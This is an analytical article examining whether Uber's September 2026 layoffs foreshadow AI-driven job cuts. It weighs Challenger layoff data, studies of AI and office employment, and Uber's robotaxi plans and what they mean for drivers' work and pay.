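LaFleur could reply that technology companies don't bear on her forecast, which concerns industries with large physical operations. Some of those industries did start to cite AI after September. "What is different is who is citing it," said Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, more than any other industry, and insurers announced 5,711, their highest monthly figure on record.

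Much of that increase probably came from Procter & Gamble, a household goods maker based in Cincinnati, Ohio, which said in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, partly because of AI. Ohio had 15,790 announced cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier, according to the November *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Procter & Gamble also contributed to August's rise in consumer products cuts, so it had begun cutting before Uber's September memo.

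The industries most like Uber's did not follow with large cuts of their own. Transportation companies announced 42,279 cuts in the first eight months of 2026 but only about 3,400 in the next three. Uber's own 3,300 could account for nearly all of those, if Challenger classed it as a transportation company rather than a technology company. Warehousing firms announced about 2,800 cuts in the same three months. The surge in transportation cuts earlier in the year came before Uber's announcement, and Challenger linked it to high costs and changing trade conditions.

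The figures through December don't support reading Uber's layoffs in September as a warning of cuts across the industry. However, three months is a short time to test a forecast about autonomous systems that are still spreading from city to city, and the figures can't rule out a later wave of restructuring in transport.

### Why the AI count can be too high

The count includes plans that may never turn into layoffs. Challenger records the figure an employer announces even if the cuts will take several years, so Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 entered the November total at once. CME Group (2026), the futures exchange company, warns in its guide to the figures that the count also doesn't separate layoffs from attrition, where an employer leaves a job empty after someone resigns or retires.

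Because each job cut is counted under only one reason, cuts with several causes can also be counted as AI layoffs. The insurer Allstate called AI a factor in its reductions. If a company cut 1,000 jobs because of weak sales, a merger and a new AI system, the count could show 1,000 AI layoffs even if the AI system alone would have led to 200.

Challenger's AI category also does not separate jobs replaced by AI from jobs cut to fund AI spending. Technology companies announced 33,361 cuts in April, and Andy Challenger said many of these companies were citing their AI spending. The April *Challenger Report* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) quotes him as adding that, whether or not individual jobs were being replaced by AI, "the money for those roles is". The category can therefore include both a programmer whose work an AI tool now does and a recruiter whose salary now pays for data centres.

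Some of the growth since 2025 in cuts attributed to AI may come from employers saying "AI" where they used to say "automation". Challenger has a separate category for "technological updates", which covers automation and possibly AI. This category had 20,219 cuts in the first nine months of 2025, more than the 17,375 explicitly attributed to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025). It had only 1,365 in the first eight months of 2026. Combining the two categories would reduce the growth between 2025 and 2026 from 160% to roughly 90%, which is still large.

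Announced job cuts outside government fell by 15% in the first eight months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while those attributed to AI grew about elevenfold. If AI was causing many additional layoffs, other causes must have weakened a great deal at the same time. That is possible, because government spending cuts and the pharmaceutical and retail industries had all pushed up the 2025 figures. But the figures are also consistent with employers attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway.

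### Why the AI count can be too low

Uber's September cuts illustrate the opposite error and show how much one company's wording can change the AI figure in a quiet month. Khosrowshahi blamed management layers and did not mention AI, so by his explanation the 3,300 jobs belong under restructuring. If Challenger put them there and AI was in fact the cause, the correct AI figure for September would be 7,261 instead of 3,961, or 17% of that month's cuts instead of 9%.

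Fiano uses Challenger's total to suggest that the trend is moving faster than companies admit in their memos. But the total is based on what companies themselves said, so it misses any motive they left out of their announcements. Uber's largest cut, which the company did not tie to AI, would add nothing to it. The July customer service cut, which Uber did tie to AI, could count, but Uber did not publish the number of jobs.

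CME Group notes that the count also leaves out jobs that a company eliminates in small batches over a long period. In late 2025 the jobs website Glassdoor called steady cuts of this kind "forever layoffs", Fortune (2025) reported. A company that cut 30 people a month because of AI might never appear in the count.

The largest omission from Challenger's count of layoffs is probably reduced hiring. An employer that leaves 500 vacancies unfilled because its staff now use AI has announced no layoffs. Uber said in the spring that it was slowing its hiring to offset the cost of AI tools, and the count doesn't include that slowdown.

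### Block, Meta and LinkedIn

The companies that cut jobs in 2026 gave quite different explanations, even when the size of the cut was similar.

| | Share of staff cut | Stated reason | Spending on AI | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, February | Nearly 40% | AI tools make smaller teams possible | No separate figure | Substitution, by its own account |
| Meta, May | 10% | Too unwieldy to move quickly | $115–135 billion of capital spending forecast for 2026, much of it for AI | Reallocation |
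| LinkedIn, 2026 | 5% | Regular business planning | Part of Microsoft's accounts | Reorganisation |
| Uber, September | About 10% | Too many layers | Over $10 billion for self-driving cars, plus AI tools | Reorganisation |

Of these companies, Block comes closest to saying that AI now does the work. Dorsey argued that the tools let a company run with fewer people and fewer layers, which goes beyond automating individual tasks. But Block had also more than tripled its staff between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, so it may have had many jobs to cut even without AI. Either cause alone would struggle to explain a reduction of nearly 40%. Block's explanation describes substitution, which may or may not be what happened.

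Meta's executives have justified job cuts by saying the company had become too unwieldy, much as Khosrowshahi did, according to Gizmodo. Meta was also spending far more on AI than on the employees it dismissed. It had about 79,000 employees at the end of 2025, so a 10% cut removes roughly 7,900 jobs. At $300,000 a job, the higher of the two estimates used for Uber, Meta would save about $2.4 billion a year, or 2% of its forecast capital spending for 2026.

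Meta is therefore a better example of a company shifting spending as a matter of policy than of one using layoffs to raise funds. CBS News (2026) reported in the spring that some technology companies say they are moving money from labour to AI. But Meta could have paid for nearly all its data centres without laying anyone off. Savings from Uber's layoffs could in principle cover a quarter to a half of its robotaxi plan over five years, so the amounts fit the funding argument better at Uber, although it had other ways to pay.

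LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, cut 5% of its staff in a year when its quarterly revenue passed $5 billion. Its leaders described the cut as regular business planning, according to HRD. That explanation is too general to identify a cause, so the cut is classed as a reorganisation only by default. LinkedIn's case still shows that a profitable, growing company can cut staff without announcing a plan to automate, which weakens LaFleur's inference from Uber's profits.

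HRD also noted that most large technology companies announcing layoffs in 2026 cited AI as a central cause, and that Uber was in a smaller group that did not. Uber's stated reasons seem closer to LinkedIn's than to Block's, which makes it a less convincing early indicator of layoffs linked to AI.

### What research finds about AI and office jobs

Company announcements can't show what would have happened without AI. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't.

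The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, with software development and customer service near the top and jobs such as nursing aide near the bottom. They then tracked employment by age in each group of occupations from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

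Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones. An update in November 2025 raised the estimate to 16%. Because this is a relative decline, the number of exposed jobs may have fallen by a different percentage. For example, if a company's less exposed jobs for young people grew from 100 to 110, a relative decline of 16% would mean its most exposed jobs fell from 100 to about 92.

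The economists compared workers within the same company in the same month. A company that loses customers or hired too many people may cut staff of all kinds, and this comparison removes any effect that is equal across its occupations. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, not in those where they use it to support their own work. Both results make AI a more convincing cause. But the study is not an experiment, and exposed occupations such as programming may also have suffered more from high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The economists found similar results after leaving out technology companies, which partly answers that objection.

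Older workers in the same occupations did not have a comparable decline. This pattern does not match Uber's September cuts well, because they affected managers and coordinators as well as other staff. Uber did not publish the ages of the people it dismissed, but few managers are in their early twenties. The study fits Uber's slower hiring much better, since people at the start of their careers depend most on new vacancies.

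A second group of researchers, at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution, looked at the whole labour market and found little change. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) used the government's monthly household survey to measure how far the mix of occupations had shifted since November 2022. Its index is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. If 100 workers went from 50 clerks and 50 carpenters to 47 and 53, the index would be 3%.

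Thirty-three months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations had shifted only about one percentage point more than it did over a similar period when the internet was spreading, and some of that shift had begun before the release. The share of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had barely changed.

The two studies are compatible because the Yale index is too coarse to detect the kind of change the Stanford economists found. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so even if each of the 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 had forced someone into a different occupation, the index would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. The index is good evidence against sudden upheaval, but it reveals little about whether AI is changing a particular kind of job at a particular kind of company.

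Data from 2026 also point to weak office hiring. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The job market is healing for everyone—except in the office* that the economy added 115,000 jobs in April, but information and finance had been losing jobs every month for over a year. In November, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

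The Burning Glass researchers attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. Their estimate depends on the pre-pandemic trend, so if office employment was growing unusually fast then, some of the missing jobs would not have appeared anyway. The timing also fits AI poorly as an explanation, because the decline began in April 2023, only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had rebuilt any work around it. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring probably explain more of the first year's decline than AI does.

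If the researchers are right about hiring, AI's main effect, at Uber or elsewhere, would show up in recruitment rather than layoffs. Uber's remarks in May about recruitment would then be a better indicator of that effect than its September memo, but not an early one, because the hiring shortfall had been building for three years.

The unemployment rate shows no sign so far that AI is replacing workers on a large scale. US employment fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, wrote of the claim that AI is displacing large numbers of people, "we are not seeing that in the labor data", according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job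 cuts* (2026).

### Whether companies use AI as a pretext

Sceptics suspect that some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice often called AI washing. For a chief executive, saying that AI has made staff more productive sounds better than admitting to hiring too many people. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, raised this suspicion in January 2026, arguing that output per worker should be growing faster if AI were replacing workers on a large scale.

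That argument works against claims of mass replacement, but it can't show whether a given company is telling the truth. The job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 amount to about 0.1% of American workers, so national productivity would hardly change even if AI took over all the work those people did.

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives around the world in December 2025 for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance*, an article in Harvard Business Review. Of these, 39% said their organisation had made small or moderate staff cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, and 21% said it had made large ones. Only 2% reported large cuts because of AI already in use.

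These results suggest that many AI layoffs are made in the expectation that software will take over the work later. Executives may sincerely expect this, so AI is not necessarily a pretext. But the software is not yet doing the work when employees leave, and the company may have to hire again if the software falls short. The survey relies on executives' own accounts and counts organisations, not jobs, so it can't be used to estimate what share of Challenger's total consists of such layoffs. It also predates most of the AI-attributed cuts of 2026, and AI tools have improved considerably since.

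Uber's July cut in customer service, which was meant to prepare the team for AI, fits this description fairly well. The September memo doesn't mention AI, so Uber wasn't using AI as a pretext there, and the accusation has to be that it hid AI's role. The lack of evidence for this is a problem for Fiano's reading, because companies that wanted investors' approval in 2026 had strong reasons to advertise their use of AI.

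Asking which work has changed is a practical way to tell whether AI caused a layoff or is only a pretext. Magrini advises employers to define a specific problem, decide how to measure success and compare the results with the old way of working. An employer that had done this could say, for example, that AI now settles 40% of refund requests and that the refund team is 40% smaller. An employer that only calls AI transformative gives no more reason to believe that AI caused its layoffs than one that cites efficiency.

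### The best case for Uber as a sign of what is coming

The most persuasive version of LaFleur's argument is about layers of management and does not depend on robotaxis. Many of these layers exist because moving information around a large company takes a lot of work. If AI makes coordination easy, companies will need fewer layers, and their executives might truthfully describe the result as a simpler structure.

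In that case AI layoffs would spread, but companies would call them reorganisation and Challenger would count them as restructuring. Restructuring was the most cited reason for job cuts in August, with 16,173, the same month that cuts attributed to AI fell sharply. Uber would be a natural place to see this first, because nearly all its engineers already used AI tools and other departments were adopting them. Rastehaieva, the most cautious of Fiano's three commentators, comes close to this view.

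The argument is plausible, but if an AI layoff can look exactly like an ordinary reorganisation, every reorganisation seems to confirm the theory. August's restructuring figure could equally reflect reorganisations that had nothing to do with AI.

### The best case against

Large technology companies were removing managers before AI tools could do much of a manager's work. In March 2023 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would cut about 10,000 jobs and remove several layers of management, on the grounds that "flatter is faster". In September 2024 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, asked each part of the company to raise the ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15% within about six months.

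Uber's change was almost the same size as Amazon's. Cutting its managers by 20% and its whole staff by 10% would raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by 14% if its managers averaged eight direct reports, and by 16% if they averaged five. Meta had adopted the same practice three and a half years earlier, and Amazon two years earlier. Uber's cuts therefore came in the middle of the pattern, and Khosrowshahi's reasons closely resemble those of the companies that went first.

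Uber's layoffs are also a poor model for how a retailer, insurer or factory would finance automation, because its robotaxis would not do the work of the staff it dismissed. A supermarket that installs self-service tills, by contrast, can pay for them with the money it saves on cashiers' wages.

The case against Uber as an early indicator is stronger than the case for it. The evidence on timing is close to conclusive for each pattern Uber might indicate: companies had been blaming AI for layoffs since 2023, removing management layers since at least that year, and moving money from staff to AI before September 2026. The case is weaker on cause, because AI may have made flat structures more attractive in 2026 than in 2023, even if it was not the original reason for them.

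### What further data could decide

Challenger's industry figures will show over the next year or two whether transport, warehousing and delivery companies restructure as autonomous vehicles spread. A rise in job cuts at these companies would support LaFleur's forecast only if it was larger where such vehicles were in use, because freight companies also cut jobs when they lose a contract or trade slows, as many did in early 2026.

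Researchers could use payroll records to test whether AI is causing companies to cut managers. They could compare companies that use AI heavily with similar companies that use it little, and measure how quickly each group cuts managers. If AI makes coordination easier, the heavy users should cut managers faster and leave those jobs unfilled. If both groups cut at the same rate, investor pressure or imitation would be a better explanation. The Stanford economists' method could be adapted for this by sorting employees by role instead of age, although job titles indicate role less reliably than birth dates indicate age.

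National data can't show why Uber made its cuts. Uber would have to show what happened to the work, for instance how many progress reports its coordinators used to write and whether software, the remaining managers or nobody writes them now.

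## November 2026: the first results after the cuts, and what robotaxis mean for drivers

On 4 November Uber published its first results since the September layoffs. Gross bookings for July to September were $59.8 billion, 20% more than a year earlier, and revenue rose 10% to $14.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Trips, including deliveries, rose 16% to 4.1 billion. Operating profit under standard accounting rules rose 30% to $1.4 billion. Revenue grew more slowly than bookings, probably because of the accounting effect of Uber's new business model in the UK.

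Uber's adjusted earnings were 88 cents a share, above the 86 cents analysts had forecast, and its free cash flow of $2.54 billion also beat estimates, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). For the last quarter of the year, Uber forecast adjusted EBITDA of $3.13 billion to $3.23 billion, which Szumski, the Morningstar analyst, called slightly soft.

### Why one quarter can't show whether the reorganisation worked

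Uber announced the layoffs on 2 September, so only the last four weeks of the quarter came after the announcement. Many of the laid-off employees were still on the payroll when the quarter ended.

Profit was also growing quickly before the layoffs could save any money. Adjusted EBITDA rose 31% to $2.96 billion, about $700 million more than a year earlier. Once fully in effect, the layoffs might save $125 million to $250 million a quarter, but even that will be hard to distinguish from growth of that size.

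The cuts probably don't explain Delivery's growth, although an effect seems more likely there because Uber merged its three delivery operations teams in September. Delivery bookings rose 22% in the quarter, compared with 18% for Mobility. Szumski credits frequent orders, the popularity of the Uber One subscription and partnerships with retailers such as Costco, none of which Uber could plausibly have built in four weeks.

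A weak fourth quarter wouldn't prove that the reorganisation had failed, either. Managers with larger teams need time to learn what their new staff do, and some projects will stall when the people running them leave. Uber could learn more if it merged the delivery teams in some countries several months before others, because it could then check whether sales grew faster in the countries that went first.

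Uber announced with its results that Jill Hazelbaker, who carried out the June cut in human resources, would step down on 30 November for a job elsewhere, just over six months after becoming president. Khosrowshahi praised her work, and there is no sign that her departure was related to the layoffs. Someone else will have to show that the simpler human resources division works better.

### How many robotaxis Uber expects to have

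In the same results, Khosrowshahi forecast that Uber's network would have about 700 fully autonomous vehicles by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 "by 2027", which presumably means the end of that year.

The number of cities makes Uber's robotaxi service look larger than the number of cars does. If Uber had 700 cars in 15 cities, its target for the end of the year, the average would be 47 cars per city. But Austin and Atlanta together already had hundreds of Waymo cars by the middle of the year, so many of the other cities must have very small fleets.

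Partners have committed 120,000 vehicles to Uber's network over the coming years, 60 times the 2,000 expected in 2027. Growing from 700 to 2,000 in a year would nearly triple the fleet, and at that rate it would reach 120,000 in late 2031.

Elon Musk has forecast much faster growth, saying that Tesla's robotaxi fleet, then about 500 cars, could "double every month", according to Sherwood News' *Uber has some autonomous ride hailing lessons for Tesla*. Doubling every month would turn 500 cars into more than two million within a year, so no company could sustain it for long. Tripling every year for five years would also be difficult, since each new city needs permits, depots and enough passengers.

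Szumski worries that a continued shortage of drivers could force Uber to adopt robotaxis before they make economic sense, and Uber may have to finance the cars itself. A $75,000 car that lasts five years costs $41 a day in depreciation, which is $1.64 a trip at 25 trips a day but $3.42 at 12. Cleaning, charging and remote support would cost extra.

### Robotaxis and human drivers compared

Uber handled 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter, or about 45 million a day. At 20 trips a day each, 700 robotaxis would make 0.03% of Uber's trips and 120,000 would make about 5%. Khosrowshahi gave a higher figure in August, often the mid-20s to low 30s, according to the FactSet transcript. The table uses 25, towards the lower end of that range, because some cars presumably make fewer.

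Robotaxis on Uber mostly compete with drivers who carry passengers, so their share of rides matters more than their share of all trips. Uber's trip total combines rides with deliveries, but we can roughly estimate the number of rides from bookings. Mobility and Delivery each had bookings of about $29 billion, excluding about $1.3 billion for Freight, and Szumski puts the gap between the two at less than $1 billion. If the average delivery order costs twice as much as the average ride, two-thirds of the trips are rides, or about 30 million a day.

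The last row compares the robotaxis with drivers of electric cars. *A Record Number Of Uber Miles Are Happening In EVs* (Dnistran, 2026) reports that about 424,000 of these drivers completed 207.4 million rides on Uber in the third quarter. Each driver averaged 5.3 rides a day, including days off and occasional drivers.

| | 700 robotaxis | 2,000 robotaxis | 120,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips a day, at 25 each | 17,500 | 50,000 | 3.0 million |
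| Share of all Uber trips | 0.04% | 0.11% | 6.7% |
| Estimated share of rides | 0.06% | 0.17% | 10% |
| Electric-car drivers who make as many trips | 3,300 | 9,400 | 564,000 |

The estimated share of rides depends on the price of a delivery order. If an order costs the same as a ride, 120,000 robotaxis would provide about 13% of rides, and if it costs three times as much, they would provide about 9%. If each robotaxi made 30 trips a day instead of 25, every figure in the table would be a fifth higher.

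One robotaxi makes about as many trips as five average drivers of electric cars, mainly because it can work all day and most drivers don't. But it would not necessarily put five people out of work. A full-time driver may make 20 trips a day, in which case the robotaxi replaces slightly more than one long shift.

Uber's growth is also large compared with its robotaxi plans. The company handled about 6 million more trips a day in the third quarter than a year earlier. About one day of growth at that rate adds as many daily trips as the 700 robotaxis would make, and six months of growth adds as many as all 120,000 would make. If growth continues near this rate, human drivers and couriers as a group could have more work in 2031 than in 2026, even with the full robotaxi fleet on the road.

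Robotaxis could reduce drivers' total pay by a larger percentage than their share of trips, because they are arriving first in cities where rides are expensive. Drivers and couriers earned about $6 a trip worldwide in the second quarter, compared with $14.33 in Uber's San Francisco example. If 120,000 robotaxis each took 25 trips a day that would have paid a driver $14.33 each, drivers would lose nearly $16 billion a year, or about 16% of what drivers and couriers now earn. The actual loss would be smaller, because many of the cars will operate in cheaper places and some of their passengers would not otherwise have taken an Uber. The same calculation for the 700 cars gives a loss of $92 million a year, less than 0.1% of earnings.

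In August, Khosrowshahi put robotaxis at "less than 0.5%" of Uber's total volume, which could give the impression that they make far more of Uber's trips than they do. He had just said that autonomous vehicles were making hundreds of thousands of trips a week. Uber's fleet alone, at 700 cars, would make only about 120,000, so he was probably describing the whole industry. In February, he had put robotaxis at 0.1% of ride-hailing trips worldwide, on and off Uber's network, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

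### Waymo in November 2026

Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Uber gives an estimated 30 million a day, or 210 million a week, about 400 times as many. But Waymo operates in only a few American cities, while Uber's figure covers more than 70 countries, so drivers in San Francisco or Phoenix face much stronger competition than the worldwide comparison suggests.

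Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, complained that Uber was a "crapshoot" because passengers could not predict whether they would get a robotaxi or a human driver. Uber replied that Waymo had decided not to have a filter for requesting only autonomous cars, according to Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026). With only a few hundred cars, a filter would have meant long waits for its users, which may be why Waymo did not want one at first.

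Ubergizmo's headline overstates the facts, because only Uber's exclusivity ends in January 2028. Uber said it would keep offering Waymo's cars for as long as the two companies agree.

Waymo's choice will depend partly on how much business Uber brings. Uber reported that Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta made 30% more trips a day than cars on robotaxi-only platforms, and that passengers waited 25% less time (Axios, *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis*, February 2026). Waymo would need a third more trips to make up for a 25% fee, slightly more than the 30% Uber reported, though a smaller fee would favour Uber. The comparison comes from Uber, and Waymo's cars might be less busy in Austin than in San Francisco for reasons unrelated to the app.

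The strongest argument for letting robotaxis expand is safety. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune. The result depends on how well Waymo matched its cars with drivers on similar roads, but the difference is so large that moderate errors in the matching would not remove it. There is less evidence on deaths, because American roads have only a little more than one death per 100 million miles.

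On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. It continued to operate on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

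Freeway trips are some of the best-paid work a driver can get. At Uber's San Francisco rates, a 25-mile trip that takes 30 minutes by freeway costs $36.65 and pays the driver about $27.50 after a 25% fee, or 92 cents a minute. The 10-mile, 20-minute trip in Uber's example pays 72 cents a minute. A robotaxi that had to use city streets would take an hour and a quarter to cover the same 25 miles at 20 miles an hour, so few passengers going to an airport would choose it.

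While the restrictions last, drivers keep many of the longer trips, and robotaxis compete mainly for short ones in the city. The restrictions also support Uber's case for a mixed network, because Uber can send a driver when a trip needs a freeway, while Waymo's own app can't. But Uber would lose this advantage if Waymo fixed the problem and regulators let its cars return, which could happen much sooner than a fleet of 120,000 cars could be built.

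Robotaxis also face obstacles on city streets. Khosrowshahi said in August that autonomous vehicles were "to some extent" slower than human drivers. He said he had also talked to governors, mayors and council members who worried about lost jobs, safety and congestion, according to Smart Cities Dive. In Washington, where Waymo was waiting for a permit, one concern was that its cars could block a presidential motorcade. Such objections can delay a launch even where the cars have a good crash record.

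### What Uber expects to happen to drivers

Uber expects human drivers and robotaxis to share its network for years. In November 2025 Khosrowshahi made this mix one of six priorities for the company, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Misses Estimates Even as Rideshare, Delivery Trips Soar*. Another was to offer more kinds of gig work. Uber had begun giving drivers small digital tasks and set up a business that labels data for AI companies. These jobs might replace some lost income, but someone who chose flexible work in a car may not want to label data, and nothing suggests that it pays as well.

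Khosrowshahi's long-term forecast is less reassuring for drivers. In February 2026 he predicted that robots could operate most of Uber's rides within 20 years (Angelo, 2026, *Uber CEO predicts most rides could be robot operated within 20 years*). Robotaxis' share of rides would have to grow by about 36% a year to go from 0.1% to 50% in that time. At that rate, it would be only about 2% after ten years. Nearly all the displacement would come in the second decade, so the small numbers of 2026 are poor evidence about the 2040s, even though they are good evidence about the next few years.

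More demand for rides could reduce the effect on drivers. Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said in August that nobody would own a car in 15 to 20 years, as Osmonbekov reported. If people sold their cars and ordered rides instead, the number of trips could grow many times over, with enough for both robotaxis and drivers. But people would probably give up their cars only if rides became much cheaper, and robotaxis could lower fares mainly by removing the driver's pay.

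In late 2026 Uber's immediate problem was a lack of drivers. Szumski described shortages outside the United States, caused partly by high fuel prices, as a new concern. Khosrowshahi confirmed that Uber was moving money from passenger discounts to driver incentives, according to *搭Uber要變貴了！* ("Uber rides are getting more expensive!", 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. The article also cites the conflict in the Middle East as a cause of the pressure on Uber. Uber had been making a similar shift in Brazil in August, so the problem appears to have spread.

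Smaller discounts seem to conflict with Khosrowshahi's promise in September to use part of the savings from the layoffs to lower prices. Uber could still do both, for example by cutting fares in the United States, where its insurance costs are falling, and reducing discounts in countries that are short of drivers. But the smaller discounts make his promise a less reliable guide to how Uber will use the savings. For now, Uber is shifting some of its spending towards drivers.

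Robotaxis can't do much about these shortages yet. In Brazil, Uber is short of motorcycle drivers, whose rides are too cheap for a $75,000 robotaxi to match. Electric cars are a quicker way to deal with high fuel prices. Uber's electric-car drivers completed 52% more rides in the third quarter than a year earlier, an increase of about 71 million. A fleet of 700 robotaxis would complete about 1.6 million rides in a quarter.

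### Whether drivers earn less where robotaxis operate

There is little evidence on drivers' pay in robotaxi cities. On an earnings call in November 2025, Khosrowshahi said drivers' earnings were healthier in markets with autonomous vehicles and demand there was improving, according to a summary in Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)* (2025). In February 2026 he called robotaxis a "growth driver" in cities such as San Francisco, Atlanta and Austin.

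Robotaxis could plausibly increase demand by attracting curious passengers and shortening waits. But the comparison is weak because robotaxi companies choose large, growing cities with many passengers, where drivers might have done well anyway. A better test would be to track drivers' hourly earnings in Austin and a similar city without robotaxis, starting before the March 2025 launch, and see whether they diverged.

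Average earnings can also rise while drivers as a group lose work. Suppose 1,000 drivers in a city make 10 trips a day each, 10,000 in total. Robotaxis then shorten waits, which raises the total to 10,500 trips, and they make 1,500 of those. That leaves 9,000 for the drivers, a loss of 10%. If 150 drivers quit, the other 850 make about 10.6 trips each and their average earnings rise by about 6%, so Khosrowshahi could correctly report healthier earnings in this city.

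Judging the effect on drivers would therefore require Uber to publish total driver earnings, the number of drivers, and hourly pay after expenses for each city. If all three fell after robotaxis arrived, with no similar fall in comparable cities, that would be strong evidence of harm. Robotaxis make such a small share of trips worldwide that any effect in 2026 would be visible only in the few cities that have hundreds of them.

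Uber has also proposed a rule in New Jersey that would reserve 85% of trips for human drivers. That would still leave robotaxis plenty of room to grow. If the same rule applied to all of Uber's estimated 30 million daily rides, robotaxis could provide 4.5 million of them, enough for 180,000 cars making 25 trips a day each. For several years, such a limit would protect drivers mainly where robotaxis were unusually common.

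The rule would matter more to Uber's competitors. If each company had to meet the 85% requirement separately, Waymo, which has no human drivers, would have to hire some to offer robotaxis through its own app, or else work with a company like Uber. If the requirement applied to the whole market instead, Waymo could operate alone until robotaxis reached 15% of all trips. Drivers would have the same share of the work under both versions, but the first would also protect Uber's role as an intermediary between robotaxi companies and their passengers.
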